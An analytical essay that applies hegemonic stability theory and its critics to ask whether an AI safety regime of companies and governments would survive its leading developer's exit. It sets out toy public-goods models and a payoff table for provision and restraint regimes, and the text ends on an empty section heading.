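# Hegemonic stability theory and whether an AI safety regime would survive the exit of its leading developer

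## What an AI safety regime is and what its leader's exit would mean

Hegemonic stability theory, from the field of international relations, holds that states cooperate when one of them is strong enough to pay for the cooperation or enforce it, and that cooperation weakens when that state declines or withdraws. *Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London, 2008) traces the theory to two cases, late Victorian Britain and the United States around the 1950s, each dominant during a period of unusually open trade and foreign exchange. Stone and colleagues call the theory "rather thoroughly discredited", but add that the distribution of power obviously matters and that the field still needs a credible account of how.

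Arrangements for AI safety also depend on a few strong parties. These are the United States government, which has brought the largest AI companies together, and the companies themselves, especially whichever has the best models at the moment. Whether such an arrangement would survive the exit of its strongest party is a slightly different question from the classic one. The classic hegemon grows weak, whereas an AI company that leaves a safety agreement may be at the height of its strength, and it continues to build models outside the agreement.

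### Regimes, public goods, free riders and hegemons

A regime is a set of shared rules, norms and procedures that guides how a group of actors behaves on one issue, whether or not it is law. The tenants of an apartment building have one if they all keep quiet after eleven and take turns with the bins, even though no lease mentions either. Political scientists usually start from the definition in Krasner's *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (1982), which adds shared principles (beliefs about facts, causes and right conduct). It also requires that the actors' expectations converge, as they do when each tenant keeps quiet partly because she expects the others to.

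Krasner distinguishes regimes from agreements, which are ad hoc and often happen only once. A regime has to be durable enough not to change with every shift in power or interest. This difference already matters in AI. After several companies slowed some of their work in the summer of 2026, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step but that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". The frontier means the models at or near the highest level of capability so far, and pacing means deliberately limiting how fast they improve so that safety work can keep up. A company's decision to pause for two weeks after an incident doesn't create a regime until its rivals can count on the pause and know what would trigger the next one.

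A public good is a benefit that nobody can keep others from enjoying and that one person's use does not reduce. A streetlight is the standard example. If Bob pays for one, he cannot stop his neighbour Sally from walking home by it, and her use leaves no less light for him. Free riding is enjoying a shared benefit without paying for it, as Sally does here. Suppose, using numbers from a worked case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, that the light costs 150 and is worth 100 to each neighbour. If they split the bill, each gains 25. If Bob pays alone, he loses 50 and Sally gains 100. If neither pays, neither gains or loses anything. Whatever Sally does, Bob does better by not paying, because he gets 100 instead of 25 if she is willing to pay, and 0 instead of a loss of 50 if she isn't. The same is true for Sally, so neither pays, although both would prefer to split the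 bill.

If Sally instead ran a hotel on the corner, the lamp would be worth 200 to her. She would pay the whole 150 and still gain 50, and Bob would get his 100 of benefit for free. Sally would then be a hegemon, an actor so much stronger than the rest that it can supply or enforce a regime largely by itself. If the hotel closed, the lamp would go out, because Bob would not pay 150 for something worth 100 to him. Hegemonic stability theory predicts roughly the same for the world economy.

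But the prediction depends on Bob being alone. Four Bobs would together value the lamp at 400 and could pay for it at 37.50 each, provided somebody organised it and everyone contributed. A larger group can also make cooperation harder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* includes David Hume's example of two neighbours who manage to drain a meadow because each can see that the work stops if he stops. Hume thought that among a thousand people, each would look for an excuse to leave the burden to the others. Much of the dispute over hegemonic stability is about which of these cases best describes the group that the hegemon leaves behind.

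### Who leads, and what they lead

In AI, "leader" can mean a government that convenes others or the leading developer, the company with the most capable models at a given time. The government supplies a venue, staff, some money, and the prospect of legislation if the talks fail. The leading developer supplies knowledge of the strongest systems, and its conduct sets the pace that rivals feel they must match. The developer's home government is a separate actor with its own interests. A developer can also lose its lead after a single model release by a rival, while states don't usually lose their rank so abruptly.

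The arrangements divide in a similar way. In a government-led arrangement, one or more states convene the parties or set the terms. In a developer-led arrangement, the companies set their own terms, individually or jointly.

The government-led arrangements include the European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, and the code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 countries issued under their Hiroshima Process (Klein and Patrick, 2024, *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*). A newer one is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact among six companies that *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes as formalised self-regulation. The developer-led arrangements include companies' own safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and the looser calls to pace AI development that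 the four biggest laboratories endorsed in September 2026 (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

Government-led and developer-led regimes overlap. The White House called the companies together for the accord, but the companies enforce it. The industry's proposals for a slowdown depend on collaboration among rivals and, to an extent, on government regulation, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026). So a government-led regime can lose its leading developer, and a change in government policy can harm a developer-led one.

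Klein and Patrick, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, expected AI governance to become a "regime complex", a set of overlapping arrangements with different members and purposes and no institution in charge of the others. In such a complex, the fate of one body would not settle whether the regime survives. A leader can leave one arrangement and stay in the rest, which limits the damage from any single exit but probably also makes exits easier. Klein and Patrick warn that overlapping bodies let dissatisfied countries look for a friendlier forum or set up a rival one.

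### Provision and restraint

Members of a provision regime supply something useful, such as money, research or testing, while members of a restraint regime hold back from something profitable or powerful. The same distinction appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on free riding, with volunteering for military service as an example of contributing resources and limiting pollution as an example of constraining oneself. The economist Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* (2007) likewise covers "mutual restraint" in a separate chapter from those on supplying and paying for global public goods.

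The first example is shared safety testing. Suppose five developers and two governments fund a laboratory that checks frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks. If the largest funder leaves, the laboratory loses money and some expertise, and its tests become less thorough. The remaining members can still raise their contributions and hire new people, and staying in puts them at little more of a disadvantage against their rivals than it did before. The one thing they cannot replace is access to the departing member's own models. If that member was the leading developer, this leaves a large gap in the testing, because its models are the ones that most need it.

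An agreed limit on capability growth works differently. Suppose the same five developers promise not to improve their models beyond a set rate each year, and the leader then breaks away. The other four cannot make up for this by slowing down further. Each month they keep to the limit, they fall further behind the leader and risk losing customers, staff and investors to it. Shops that agree to close on Sundays face the same problem when one of them opens. It takes trade from the shops that stay closed, and each further defection makes staying closed more expensive for the rest.

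In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. In an essay that Lawfare quotes, Anthropic says it expects that it would slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Conditional promises like this can help a restraint regime start, but they can also help it unravel, because a single frontier developer that visibly speeds up releases all the others from their promises.

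Barrett's chapters on public goods help show how much one exit would matter. Some goods, such as diverting an asteroid, need only a single best effort, so one capable supplier is enough. Others depend on everyone's combined effort. With a third kind, weakest-link goods, the level depends on whoever contributes least. Shared testing falls somewhere between a single best effort and a combined one. A limit on capability growth is close to a weakest-link good, except that only developers able to reach the frontier count. A small company far behind could ignore the limit for years without much effect.

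Regimes also differ in whether they can penalize a member for leaving. Stone and colleagues point out that the members of some regimes can deny outsiders the benefits, as China found during its long wait to join the World Trade Organization, while in other regimes this is impractical. France lost little security when Charles de Gaulle took it out of NATO's military cooperation, because its allies could hardly defend the front line facing the Warsaw Pact without also defending France. Members of a testing laboratory can withhold results from a company that leaves, but members of an agreement to limit capabilities have no similar penalty, because a company that leaves still benefits from any safety their restraint provides and keeps its lead.

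A harder objection to any restraint regime is Krasner's argument that regimes cannot matter in zero-sum situations, where each actor wants above all to widen the gap between itself and the others. He cites the political scientist Robert Jervis on how few regimes exist in military security. If AI developers care mainly about being ahead, they have no shared interest to support an agreed limit. But if they also fear what their own systems might do, they all prefer some other outcome to an unrestrained race, and a regime could help them reach it. Most likely they want both to be ahead and to avoid that danger, but outsiders can only guess how much weight they give to each.

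Real proposals often mix the two types. In late 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published legislative principles that combine testing, auditing and embedded evaluators with a speed limit and pacing. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors with continuing access to a developer's systems and staff, much like an employee's. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the principles one by one. Testing can also become restraint while still being called testing, because members give something up once a failed test delays a product.

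### Ways of leaving

Exit means ceasing to take part in a regime, and an actor can do it without announcing anything. Formal withdrawal, as when France left NATO's military cooperation, is the most visible way. Refusing to sign a renewal has nearly the same effect and breaks no rule. The leader can exit this way by letting the old text lapse if the agreement has an end date or if members must rewrite it as the technology changes.

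Quiet non-compliance, in which a member keeps its seat but stops doing what it promised, is harder to judge. Krasner illustrates this with the long-standing regime that protects diplomats. Spies who use diplomatic cover and governments that bug embassies weaken that regime, but they do so secretly, which suggests that they still accept the norm in public. Iran's seizure of American diplomats, by contrast, challenged the norm itself. A secret breach of a limit on AI capabilities could be as dangerous as an open one, but the other members would keep complying until somebody found out, so the effect on the regime might come late and all at once.

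A developer can also rewrite its own commitments. Early versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released a substantially different third version. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company's main justification was a collective action problem, since catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from inside the company, acknowledges a move away from "hard commitments" but notes that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key promises if other developers were not keeping similar ones. On that reading the company broke no promise. Insofar as the revision weakened the commitments, it was still a form of exit,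 and an easy one because nobody else had to agree.

The remaining forms of exit can happen even if the leader doesn't want to leave. The company may go bankrupt or be bought by a rival, and a new owner that takes over its models and staff may not feel bound by its voluntary promises. A government may also order the company out of the regime, for instance by forbidding it to show its models to foreign testers. The classic theory is little help with either case because it deals with sovereign states, which have no owner who could sell them and no authority above them.

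How the leader exits matters because it changes what the other developers face. If the leader goes bankrupt and nobody buys it, it won't race ahead of them, so even a restraint regime might survive. The outlook is much worse if the leader rewrites its promises and keeps its best models. If a government orders the leader out, the others may keep a place for it in the hope that a later government lifts the order.

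### What would count as survival

A regime can survive its leader's exit in one sense and fail in another, so it helps to keep three tests apart.

The easiest test of a regime's survival to apply is whether its body still exists, meaning that it has members, meets and answers enquiries. Existence alone is weak evidence, because organisations can continue long after anyone relies on them. A regime can also survive the closure of its body. Krasner distinguishes changes in rules and procedures, which happen within a regime, from changes in principles and norms, which replace it. A testing body might close and its work move elsewhere while the norm of outside testing continues.

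A regime's survival also depends on whether its members still comply. Krasner argues that a regime weakens when practice drifts from its rules, even if nobody has repealed them. But members can comply for reasons unrelated to the regime. In the Korean War, both sides observed limits such as not bombing each other's sanctuaries. Jervis declined to call this a regime because the limits followed from short-term calculation, and behaviour changed when the calculation did. Similarly, if an AI company stays under a capability limit because it cannot get enough chips, its compliance does not show that the regime is constraining it. Compliance is also weaker evidence when the rules require little. Stone and colleagues describe a recurring trade-off between broad membership and deep commitments, so a regime might keep its remaining members after an exit by requiring less of them.

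The last test is whether the risk is still lower than it would be if the regime had never existed. The regime doesn't have to reduce risk as much as it did at its best before the exit. Suppose the leading developer leaves the testing laboratory and the other four go on submitting every model. The body exists and its members comply perfectly, yet the most capable systems now go untested. How well the regime does on this test depends on how much of the danger comes from the leader's models. If several companies' systems could help an attacker break into a power grid, testing four developers out of five still prevents some harm. Anyone can count members, and inspectors with enough access can check compliance, but estimating what would have happened without the regime is, for AI, still mostly a matter of judgement.

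## Hegemonic stability theory and its critics

### Kindleberger and the missing stabiliser

Charles Kindleberger, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out the first version of the theory in *The World in Depression* (1973). He argued that the slump that began in 1929 spread so far and lasted so long because no country was stabilising the world economy. Britain had done so in the nineteenth century but no longer could, and the United States was able to but unwilling. According to Kirkus Reviews' summary when the book came out, it describes a Britain that turned towards the Commonwealth out of worry about the pound and jobs at home, and a Washington that also put its domestic interests first.

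As Webb and Krasner (1989) reconstruct the argument in *Hegemonic stability theory*, a small or medium-sized country knows that its own contribution will barely change whether the world economy is stable, so it free rides. Only a very large country can bring about that stability by itself.

Kindleberger listed what the leading country has to do, and Gilpin (1987) quotes the list in *The Political Economy of International Relations*. The leader keeps its market open to distress goods, which producers elsewhere must sell at almost any price because demand has collapsed. It keeps lending abroad, preferably more when times are bad. It also acts as lender of last resort, supplying cash in a panic when credit has frozen. For a world of flexible exchange rates and linked capital markets, Kindleberger added some management of those rates and some coordination of countries' monetary policies.

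Most of these jobs matter chiefly in a crisis. On Kindleberger's account, Britain's emergency lending moderated the panics of 1825, 1836, 1847, 1866 and 1907, and in 1929 nobody did the same. The comparison is weak because it covers only six crises and much else was different by 1929, after a world war and the debts it left. But it does give the theory a definite prediction, that a regime may run normally for years after its leader has gone and then fail at the first serious shock because nobody takes on the emergency role. For an AI safety regime, the shock might be a major accident with a frontier model.

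Kindleberger also distinguished the ability to lead from the willingness to lead. A leading developer that leaves a safety agreement is more like the United States in 1930, which had the means to lead but declined to use them, than like Britain, which lacked the means.

### Krasner's test on trade

Three years later, Krasner's *State Power and the Structure of International Trade* (1976) tested a related argument against a century and a half of trade history. Krasner assumes that governments want four things: national income, economic growth, social stability and political power. Free trade raises every country's income, and small countries gain most. It also threatens social stability, because cheap imports force farmers and workers into other trades. This threat is smaller in a large, advanced country, which trades a smaller share of what it produces and whose workers switch jobs more easily.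 Political power depends on who would suffer more if trade stopped. A large, advanced country would suffer less, so it can threaten to close its market to get other things it wants.

A country both larger and more advanced than its partners therefore benefits from free trade on all four counts, at least while its lead is growing. It can offer the others access to its market, or threaten to undercut them in third countries. Small countries go along because the extra income matters so much to them. Krasner found medium-sized countries hard to predict.

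Stephen Krasner thought trade could be open without a hegemon. He expected openness in a world of many small, highly developed countries, though they might have trouble agreeing on a currency to trade in. He expected a world with a few very large countries at unequal levels of development to stay closed. The effect of a hegemon's exit on trade therefore depends on which of these worlds follows.

Krasner measured openness by tariffs, the ratio of trade to national income, and how much trade stayed inside regional blocs. He measured power by comparing the leading countries with their nearest rivals on income per head, size of economy, and shares of world trade and investment. In 1880, for example, Britain's share of world trade was 2.2 times that of France. He then examined six periods.

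| Period | Leading power | World trade | Does the theory explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–1879 | Britain, rising | Opened | Yes |
| 1880–1900 | Britain, starting to slip | Closed modestly | Yes |
| 1900–1913 | Britain, still slipping | Opened | No |
| 1919–1939 | United States, strongest but not leading | Closed | No |
| 1945–1960 | United States, dominant | Opened | Yes |
| 1960–1976 | United States, slipping | Opened further | No |

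The years between the wars are the hardest for the theory to explain. The United States had become the strongest economy, yet it raised tariffs in 1922 and again in 1930, and the second increase set off a wave of protectionism in other countries. In 1933, before governments met in London to repair the monetary system, President Roosevelt took the dollar off gold, which undid the assumption on which the meeting was based. Krasner leaves open whether the United States was yet big enough to open world trade by itself, since its share of that trade in 1928 was only 26 per cent larger than the next largest country's.

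The theory fits only three of the six periods, and in the others trade policy lagged behind changes in power. Britain kept to free trade long after its lead had started to shrink, and the United States adopted free trade long after it had gained the lead. Krasner attributes the delay to the domestic effects of earlier policies. When Britain abolished its tariffs on imported grain in 1846, it strengthened exporters and the bankers of the City of London and, over time, weakened the farmers who would have asked for protection. By 1900 the supporters of free trade were the more powerful groups. In the United States a century of tariffs had had the opposite effect, and the congressional committees that set them tended to settle disputes between industries by protecting all of them. Krasner thinks it takes a catastrophe to change such entrenched policies, as the Depression and the Second World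 War eventually did in the United States.

This amendment makes the theory more believable and harder to test. If the delay can be of any length, defenders can answer any example of a regime that outlived its leader by saying it hasn't collapsed yet. Webb and Krasner admitted in 1989 that nobody had yet analysed the delays systematically. Still, the mechanism is useful. A safety regime would probably last longer after its leader left if it had already built up groups with a stake in it, such as testing firms and the company staff who work with them.

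### Gilpin's self-interested hegemon

Robert Gilpin, a political scientist at Princeton, put more weight than Kindleberger on how the hegemon itself benefits. Kindleberger tended to see the leader as serving the world economy. Gilpin thought the United States led after 1945 out of enlightened self-interest and for its own security. In his account, it wanted to spread its values and tie its allies to it, and it tolerated European and Japanese discrimination against American exports for two decades because the alliance mattered more.

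In Gilpin's account, the hegemon sets up regimes, stops members from cheating and free riding, and presses them to share the costs. It can do this because others need its market, capital and technology, which it can open to friends and close to opponents. It also profits from issuing the money that everyone else uses. But he doesn't think power is sufficient. The Soviet Union dominated its bloc without creating open markets there. The hegemon must itself believe in open markets, and the other major powers must share an interest in them, because it can encourage powerful states to follow the rules but can't compel them.

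Gilpin also explains why hegemons lose their position. Open trade spreads technology and industry to other countries, some of which become competitors. The hegemon also spends heavily on defence, and its citizens tire of partners who seem to gain more than the hegemon does. He estimates that British hegemony lasted over a century, while American hegemony was in decline after about three decades. A declining hegemon is tempted to use its remaining power for quick advantage. Gilpin believes the United States began to do this in the late 1960s and by the 1980s had become a "predatory hegemon", a term he borrows from the political scientist John Conybeare.

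So the other members of a regime may face trouble well before the leader leaves. If Gilpin is right, they should expect a leader whose advantage is shrinking to demand special treatment, and by the time it leaves, they may value its membership less than they once did.

### Paying for the lamp or collecting for it

The effect of a leader's exit depends on whether the leader pays for a public good or makes others pay. Sally the hotel owner, who paid for the whole lamp and let her neighbours use it for free, was a benevolent leader, even though she gained by it. Suppose instead that she is landlord to four Bobs and adds 50 to each one's rent for lighting. She collects 200, spends 150 and keeps 50 as profit. Each Bob still gains, since he pays 50 for something worth 100 to him. Sally's leadership is coercive if the Bobs pay because she could evict them.

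When the benevolent Sally leaves, the street is short of 150, whereas when the landlord leaves, it lacks only someone to collect the money. The four Bobs could light the lamp themselves for less than the landlord charged, so they would be better off without her if they could organise it. If each waits for the others to pay, the lamp goes out. It also goes out if they never wanted it and paid only to keep their homes, but in that case they won't miss it.

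A regime that loses a benevolent leader should therefore run short of resources, and its members should want the leader back. A regime that loses a coercive leader should first lose the rules that members followed only under pressure, while rules they want anyway may survive on terms that suit them better. Real hegemons have been benevolent and coercive at the same time. Krasner describes how Britain supplied confidence and emergency lending to the richer countries' monetary system while it forced India into the world economy and repeatedly intervened in Latin America.

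Versions of the theory also differ on whether the members fear each other. In a pure public-goods account, everyone wants the regime and they disagree only about who contributes. Krasner and Gilpin also allow for rivals, who may turn down a deal that makes both of them richer if it makes the other relatively stronger. Webb and Krasner call this the security version of the theory and point out that most of the later debate ignored it. This version is more relevant to a restraint regime, whose members worry less about who contributes than about falling behind.

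### Keohane's reply

Robert Keohane coined the phrase "theory of hegemonic stability" in 1980. Gilpin notes that people often mistake Keohane for one of the theory's main supporters, when he was its best-known critic. Keohane criticized the theory in *The demand for international regimes* (1982) and at full length in *After Hegemony* (1984).

Keohane accepts his opponents' premise that states are selfish and calculating. He asks why such states so often fail to make deals that would benefit all of them, and takes his answer from economics. Ronald Coase had argued that people with conflicting interests could bargain their way to an efficient outcome without any authority over them, provided that it was clear who was liable for what, everyone had full information and bargaining cost nothing. World politics meets none of these conditions. Governments don't know what other governments are doing,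 no court can reliably enforce their promises, and negotiations are slow and expensive. Keohane argues that regimes are valuable because they partly remedy these problems.

A regime reduces transaction costs, the costs of making and keeping agreements. Once governments have settled who negotiates, where and under which procedures, each further deal is easier to reach. A regime also supplies information. Members report what they do and others check it, so a government has less reason to fear that it is the only one keeping its word. Finally, a regime makes reputation matter, because the same governments meet year after year on many linked subjects. One that breaks an inconvenient rule today may find it harder to get an agreement it wants tomorrow.

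A regime may survive the loss of its hegemon because its members have already paid much of the cost of building it. Suppose that of the 150 for the streetlight, 130 went on the post and the cable and only 20 on electricity. The hotel closes and Sally leaves. Bob would never have paid for the whole light, but the post and cable are already in place, so he pays the 20 for electricity. Similarly, governments that would not build a regime today may have good reason to keep the one they have. Keohane argues that regimes create a demand for their own continuance even when the conditions that produced them change, and that past cooperation can make up "to some extent" for the loss of a dominant power.

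Keohane concedes much to the theory in *After Hegemony*. He writes that in the creation of regimes hegemony "often plays an important role, even a crucial one", and that the economic regimes of his time took shape under American leadership. He also regards hegemony as a kind of cooperation, though an unequal one. By titling his chapter on the regimes America had built "The Incomplete Decline of Hegemonic Regimes", he grants that they had declined. And his argument applies only where states still have interests in common, because institutions can help states act on shared interests but can't create them.

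In a 1986 passage that Gilpin quotes, Kindleberger agrees with Keohane that regimes are easier to maintain than to establish. It took eighty years to create the World Health Organization and get it working, he notes, although every country stood to gain from controlling disease. But he adds that without "infusions of attention and money" regimes decay in the long run. He titled his review of Keohane's book *Hierarchy versus inertial cooperation*, and their remaining dispute was about that inertia. Both men expected a regime to continue for a time after its leader stopped supporting it, but they disagreed about how long it would last and who would pay to maintain it.

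Keohane's argument applies less well when the leader leaves the regime, for two reasons. First, he was writing about a United States that he thought had lost its dominance but that still belonged to the regimes it had built. A member that leaves stops reporting, which removes some of the information that made the regime worth keeping. Second, the money already spent on a secretariat, procedures and inspectors makes a regime cheap to run, but it doesn't make the rules easy to obey. Keohane's reasoning therefore suits a shared testing laboratory, where members mainly have to cover running costs, better than a limit on AI capabilities. Good inspectors could reassure the developers that keep to such a limit about each other's compliance, but they could do nothing about the developer that left.

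### Two hegemons and a movable date

Gilpin himself says that the theory can't be proved or disproved, because there have been only two liberal hegemons. Looking at money as well as trade doesn't add independent evidence, since it involves the same two countries and the same gap between them. *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System* recounts that scholars credit Britain with the gold standard and the United States with the Bretton Woods system, and blame the instability between the wars on the lack of a hegemon. Some writers add the Netherlands in the seventeenth century. Gilpin leaves it out because, although it had the leading economy, it never had comparable influence over the international system. That may well be right, but it comes close to choosing the hegemons by whether they produced the order that the theory says hegemons produce.

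Krasner's own figures rank Britain differently depending on the measure of power. In 1860, at the height of British free trade, Britain's economy was about three quarters the size of America's, and its income per head was slightly lower. But its share of world trade was by far the largest, about twice that of France. If power is measured by the size of the economy, the great age of free trade opened under the second-largest power.

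The end of American hegemony is just as hard to date. Webb and Krasner report that Kindleberger put it somewhere between 1963 and 1971 and Gilpin after the mid-1960s, while Krasner saw serious decline beginning as early as 1960. In the 1970s all three warned of instability and closing markets. Webb and Krasner later found that the American share of the rich countries' combined output had fallen from 58 per cent in 1953 to 40 per cent in 1970, but was still 40 per cent in 1986. World trade kept growing faster than output, at 6.0 per cent a year against 4.3 per cent in the 1970s and 2.9 per cent against 2.1 per cent from 1980 to 1987. International bank credit rose from 12 billion dollars in 1964 to 1,485 billion in 1985.

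Some of the evidence supported the theory. Quotas and similar barriers covered 20 per cent of the manufactured goods that rich countries consumed in 1980 and 30 per cent in 1983, and exchange rates had become less stable. But Webb and Krasner concluded that the world economy had "performed too well, and remained too open" for it to be true both that stability requires a hegemon and that America had ceased to be one.

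One possible defence of the theory is that the United States was still a hegemon, though a fading one. That fits the facts, but it means the warnings of the 1970s were about something that hadn't happened. It also removes much of Keohane's evidence, because regimes that survived into the 1980s would not have outlived their hegemon. The economist Brad DeLong, a former student of Kindleberger's, makes this point in *A Note on the Closing of the Path to Future U.S. Hegemony*, arguing that America's capacity to lead was rising when Keohane wrote and did not fall below its 1970s level until 2016. His essay is a polemic and gives no measurements for this, but Webb and Krasner's figures at least support the view that the American decline had paused. If so, the 1980s did not provide a clear test of either side's claims.

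Another defence is that the theory's real test is a crisis, which was Kindleberger's main concern. In the debt crisis of the early 1980s, the United States still kept its market open and found emergency finance for the largest Third World debtors, so the world had not yet had to manage without it. Webb and Krasner give most weight to a defence based on alliances. The countries that traded so freely with each other were Japan and the members of NATO. They had little reason to mind if a partner gained more than they did, since a richer ally made them safer. The United States restricted trade with the Soviet bloc, whose gains were a danger, even at a cost to American exporters. On this reading, the theory's general prediction fails and is replaced by a narrower one, that regimes among friends can do without a dominant leader much more easily than regimes among rivals. AI companies compete for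 the same customers and staff, and some of them answer to rival governments, so the postwar trade record is weaker evidence than it first appears that their agreements could do without a leader.

Critics have also questioned whether the goods a hegemon supplies are public. A country can shut another out of its market, and the main beneficiaries of open trade are few enough to bargain with each other and punish cheats. Gilpin accepts that this weakens the case for needing a hegemon, though he thinks bargaining became harder as the number of important states grew. Duncan Snidal built on the same point to argue that a small group of remaining states, a k-group, could supply what the hegemon once did. Even Kindleberger allowed that several countries might lead together, which would share the burden and make leadership look less like a cover for domination. He and Gilpin thought this was possible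 but unlikely.

### Leaders and willing followers

Most of these authors measure hegemony by what the leader has, but recent work pays more attention to whether anyone follows it. Fang and Zhang (2025), in *Reconceptualizing Technological Leadership*, distinguish leading, which means being ahead, from leadership, which means setting rules and standards that others accept. They note that Usain Bolt was the world's fastest sprinter for years, but his competitors didn't regard him as their leader. By contrast, Sebastian Coe, a former Olympic champion, became president of World Athletics and changed how the sport is run. They also argue that buying or copying the best product doesn't amount to following its maker. Japanese carmakers, for example, studied American factories closely in order to beat them.

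Fang and Zhang apply this to the rivalry between the United States and China over AI and conclude that the outcome will depend mainly on which of them can attract and keep followers. Their approach risks making the conclusion true by definition, because a leader without followers doesn't count as a leader. They also rely on the case of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company whose equipment many countries banned after the United States did. Those countries may have shared the American view of the risks or feared displeasing the United States, and we can't tell which from the bans alone.

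Even so, the distinction matters when a member leaves, because the company with the best models may not be the one others follow on safety. If it leaves a regime whose rules came from elsewhere, the remaining members lose no guidance, though they still face a stronger competitor outside it. A government or company that others trust could do more harm by leaving, even if its models are worse. Gilpin already held that other states accept a hegemon partly for its prestige, and that its position weakens once they see it as merely serving itself. DeLong likewise thinks a leader needs others to be confident that it will follow through. That trust doesn't return automatically when the leader does, so a regime whose leader leaves and later rejoins may not recover its old strength.

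### Rival predictions for a leader's exit

The accounts differ on how soon a regime would weaken after its leader leaves and which members would leave next. The table shows what each account implies. Where an account covers only a leader's decline, the table extends it to a leader's exit.

| Account | What should happen after the exit | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Kindleberger's benevolent leader | Routine work continues for a time, money runs short, and the regime fails in the next crisis unless another leader steps in | The remaining members get through a serious crisis together, with none of them carrying most of the cost |
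| The coercive leader, as in Gilpin's later hegemon | Members quickly drop the rules they obeyed under pressure and keep or renegotiate those they want | Members go on bearing costs they dislike although nobody can make them |
| Krasner's delayed adjustment | Little changes at first because groups that benefit defend the regime, and then an outside shock ends it abruptly | The regime declines at once and steadily, or survives a large shock |
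| The security version in Webb and Krasner | Allies stay in; rivals leave soon after the leader, above all where staying means falling behind | Rivals go on restraining themselves while the leader pulls ahead |
| Keohane's functional theory | The regime persists where members still share an interest and can check on each other, but they rarely manage to create a new one | An established, well-monitored regime collapses quickly although its members' interests have not changed |
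| Willing followers, as in Fang and Zhang | The regime holds if members had accepted its rules as their own, however strong the leaver was | Members who had freely adopted the rules abandon them as soon as the strongest one goes |

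## Models and experiments on cooperation after the largest member leaves

Accounts of hegemonic stability disagree partly because they make different assumptions about how much each member gains from cooperating and whether the remaining members could sustain cooperation without the largest one. In a formal model, the author states these assumptions as numbers, so others can check what follows from them. Researchers can also put real people in a similar position in an experiment and record what they do.

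### The smallest group that can carry on

Snidal, in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory* (1985), argued that the theory depends on two assumptions, that the good is public and that the states other than the hegemon cannot act together. He thought the second was probably false. When a hegemon declines, some other states become relatively larger, and a large state can see that its own contribution makes a difference. Snidal used simple models to show that the hegemon's decline can leave the states better off in total than at the height of its power, with the gains shared more fairly.

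His argument depends on the k-group, the smallest group of members who gain from cooperating even if everyone else free rides. While Sally's hotel was open, the k-group was Sally alone. Once it has closed, the k-group is two Bobs, since two who split the bill for the lamp both gain even if the other two pay nothing.

A k-group, meaning a group just large enough to gain from providing a good without outside help, won't necessarily act. If any two of four neighbours could pay for a streetlight and still benefit, each would rather be one of the two who don't pay, so they may all wait for each other and leave the street dark. Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, agreed with Snidal that cooperation can outlast hegemony, but they thought his argument was ill-founded and built a different model to support the claim.

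Stone and colleagues later modelled how a coalition changes when its leader shrinks, and found that a weaker leader had more members but each did less. In their model, the largest state announces how much effort each member must make, and the others decide whether to join. If a member shirks, everybody stops contributing for a few rounds. They ran the model on thousands of randomly generated worlds in which the sizes of the other states always added up to 2. In worlds of ten states with evenly spread sizes, reducing the leader's size from 1 to 0.65 reduced the effort required of each member from 7.40 to 5.04. It also raised the joining states' share of the others' combined size from 54 to 62 per cent. In worlds with many small states, that share rose from 32 to 44 per cent.

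Both models deal with a leader that declines but stays. Snidal's fading hegemon can still belong to the k-group, and the leader in Stone and colleagues' model sets the terms however small it gets. If the leader leaves, the k-group must consist entirely of followers.

### Five developers, one of which leaves

An invented example shows how much this depends on the type of regime. Five AI developers can each contribute 10 per round to cooperate. The leader has the strongest models, so its contribution is worth 12 to every member, including itself, while each of the four followers' contributions is worth 4. A developer that doesn't contribute still benefits from the others' contributions.

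When all five cooperate, each receives 12 from the leader's contribution and 16 from the followers', and pays 10, for a net of 18. If the leader leaves a provision regime, such as a shared testing laboratory, each follower still receives 4 × 4 = 16 and pays 10, for a net of 6. If the leader leaves a restraint regime, each remaining member also loses 9 to the unrestrained leader, perhaps in customers and staff, for a net of −3.

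| Situation | Benefit to each follower | Cost of cooperating | Loss to the leader | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five cooperate | 28 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Leader leaves a provision regime | 16 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Leader leaves a restraint regime | 16 | 10 | 9 | −3 |
| Nobody cooperates | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The followers in the restraint regime do better by disbanding, which returns them to 0, provided that a follower can avoid the loss of 9 by dropping its own restraint. If the leader is too far ahead to catch, a follower would lose the 9 anyway. Disbanding would then leave it at −9, and the group would do better to stay together. So a leader with a moderate advantage may damage a restraint regime more by leaving than one with an overwhelming advantage would.

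In the provision regime the k-group is three followers, since with three contributions each receives 12 after contributing 10. The regime would still be worth having if it lost the leader and one follower. In the restraint regime each member has to recover 19, its contribution of 10 plus a loss of 9 to the leader. That would take five followers, and only four are left. If each lost only 3 to the leader, the four would net 3 each and could continue. The result depends on how much a restrained company loses to an unrestrained one, which depends partly on how far ahead the leader is.

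The leader's incentives also differ. In the provision regime it gets 18 by staying and 16 by leaving, since leaving saves it 10 but loses it the 12 it gained from its own work. It would leave only for a reason outside the table, such as a government order. In the restraint regime, if the leader gains whatever the followers lose, it gets 16 from their restraint and 36 from their customers, or 52 in all, for as long as they hold back. It therefore has a strong incentive to leave and to hide that it has left.

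### How patient the followers have to be

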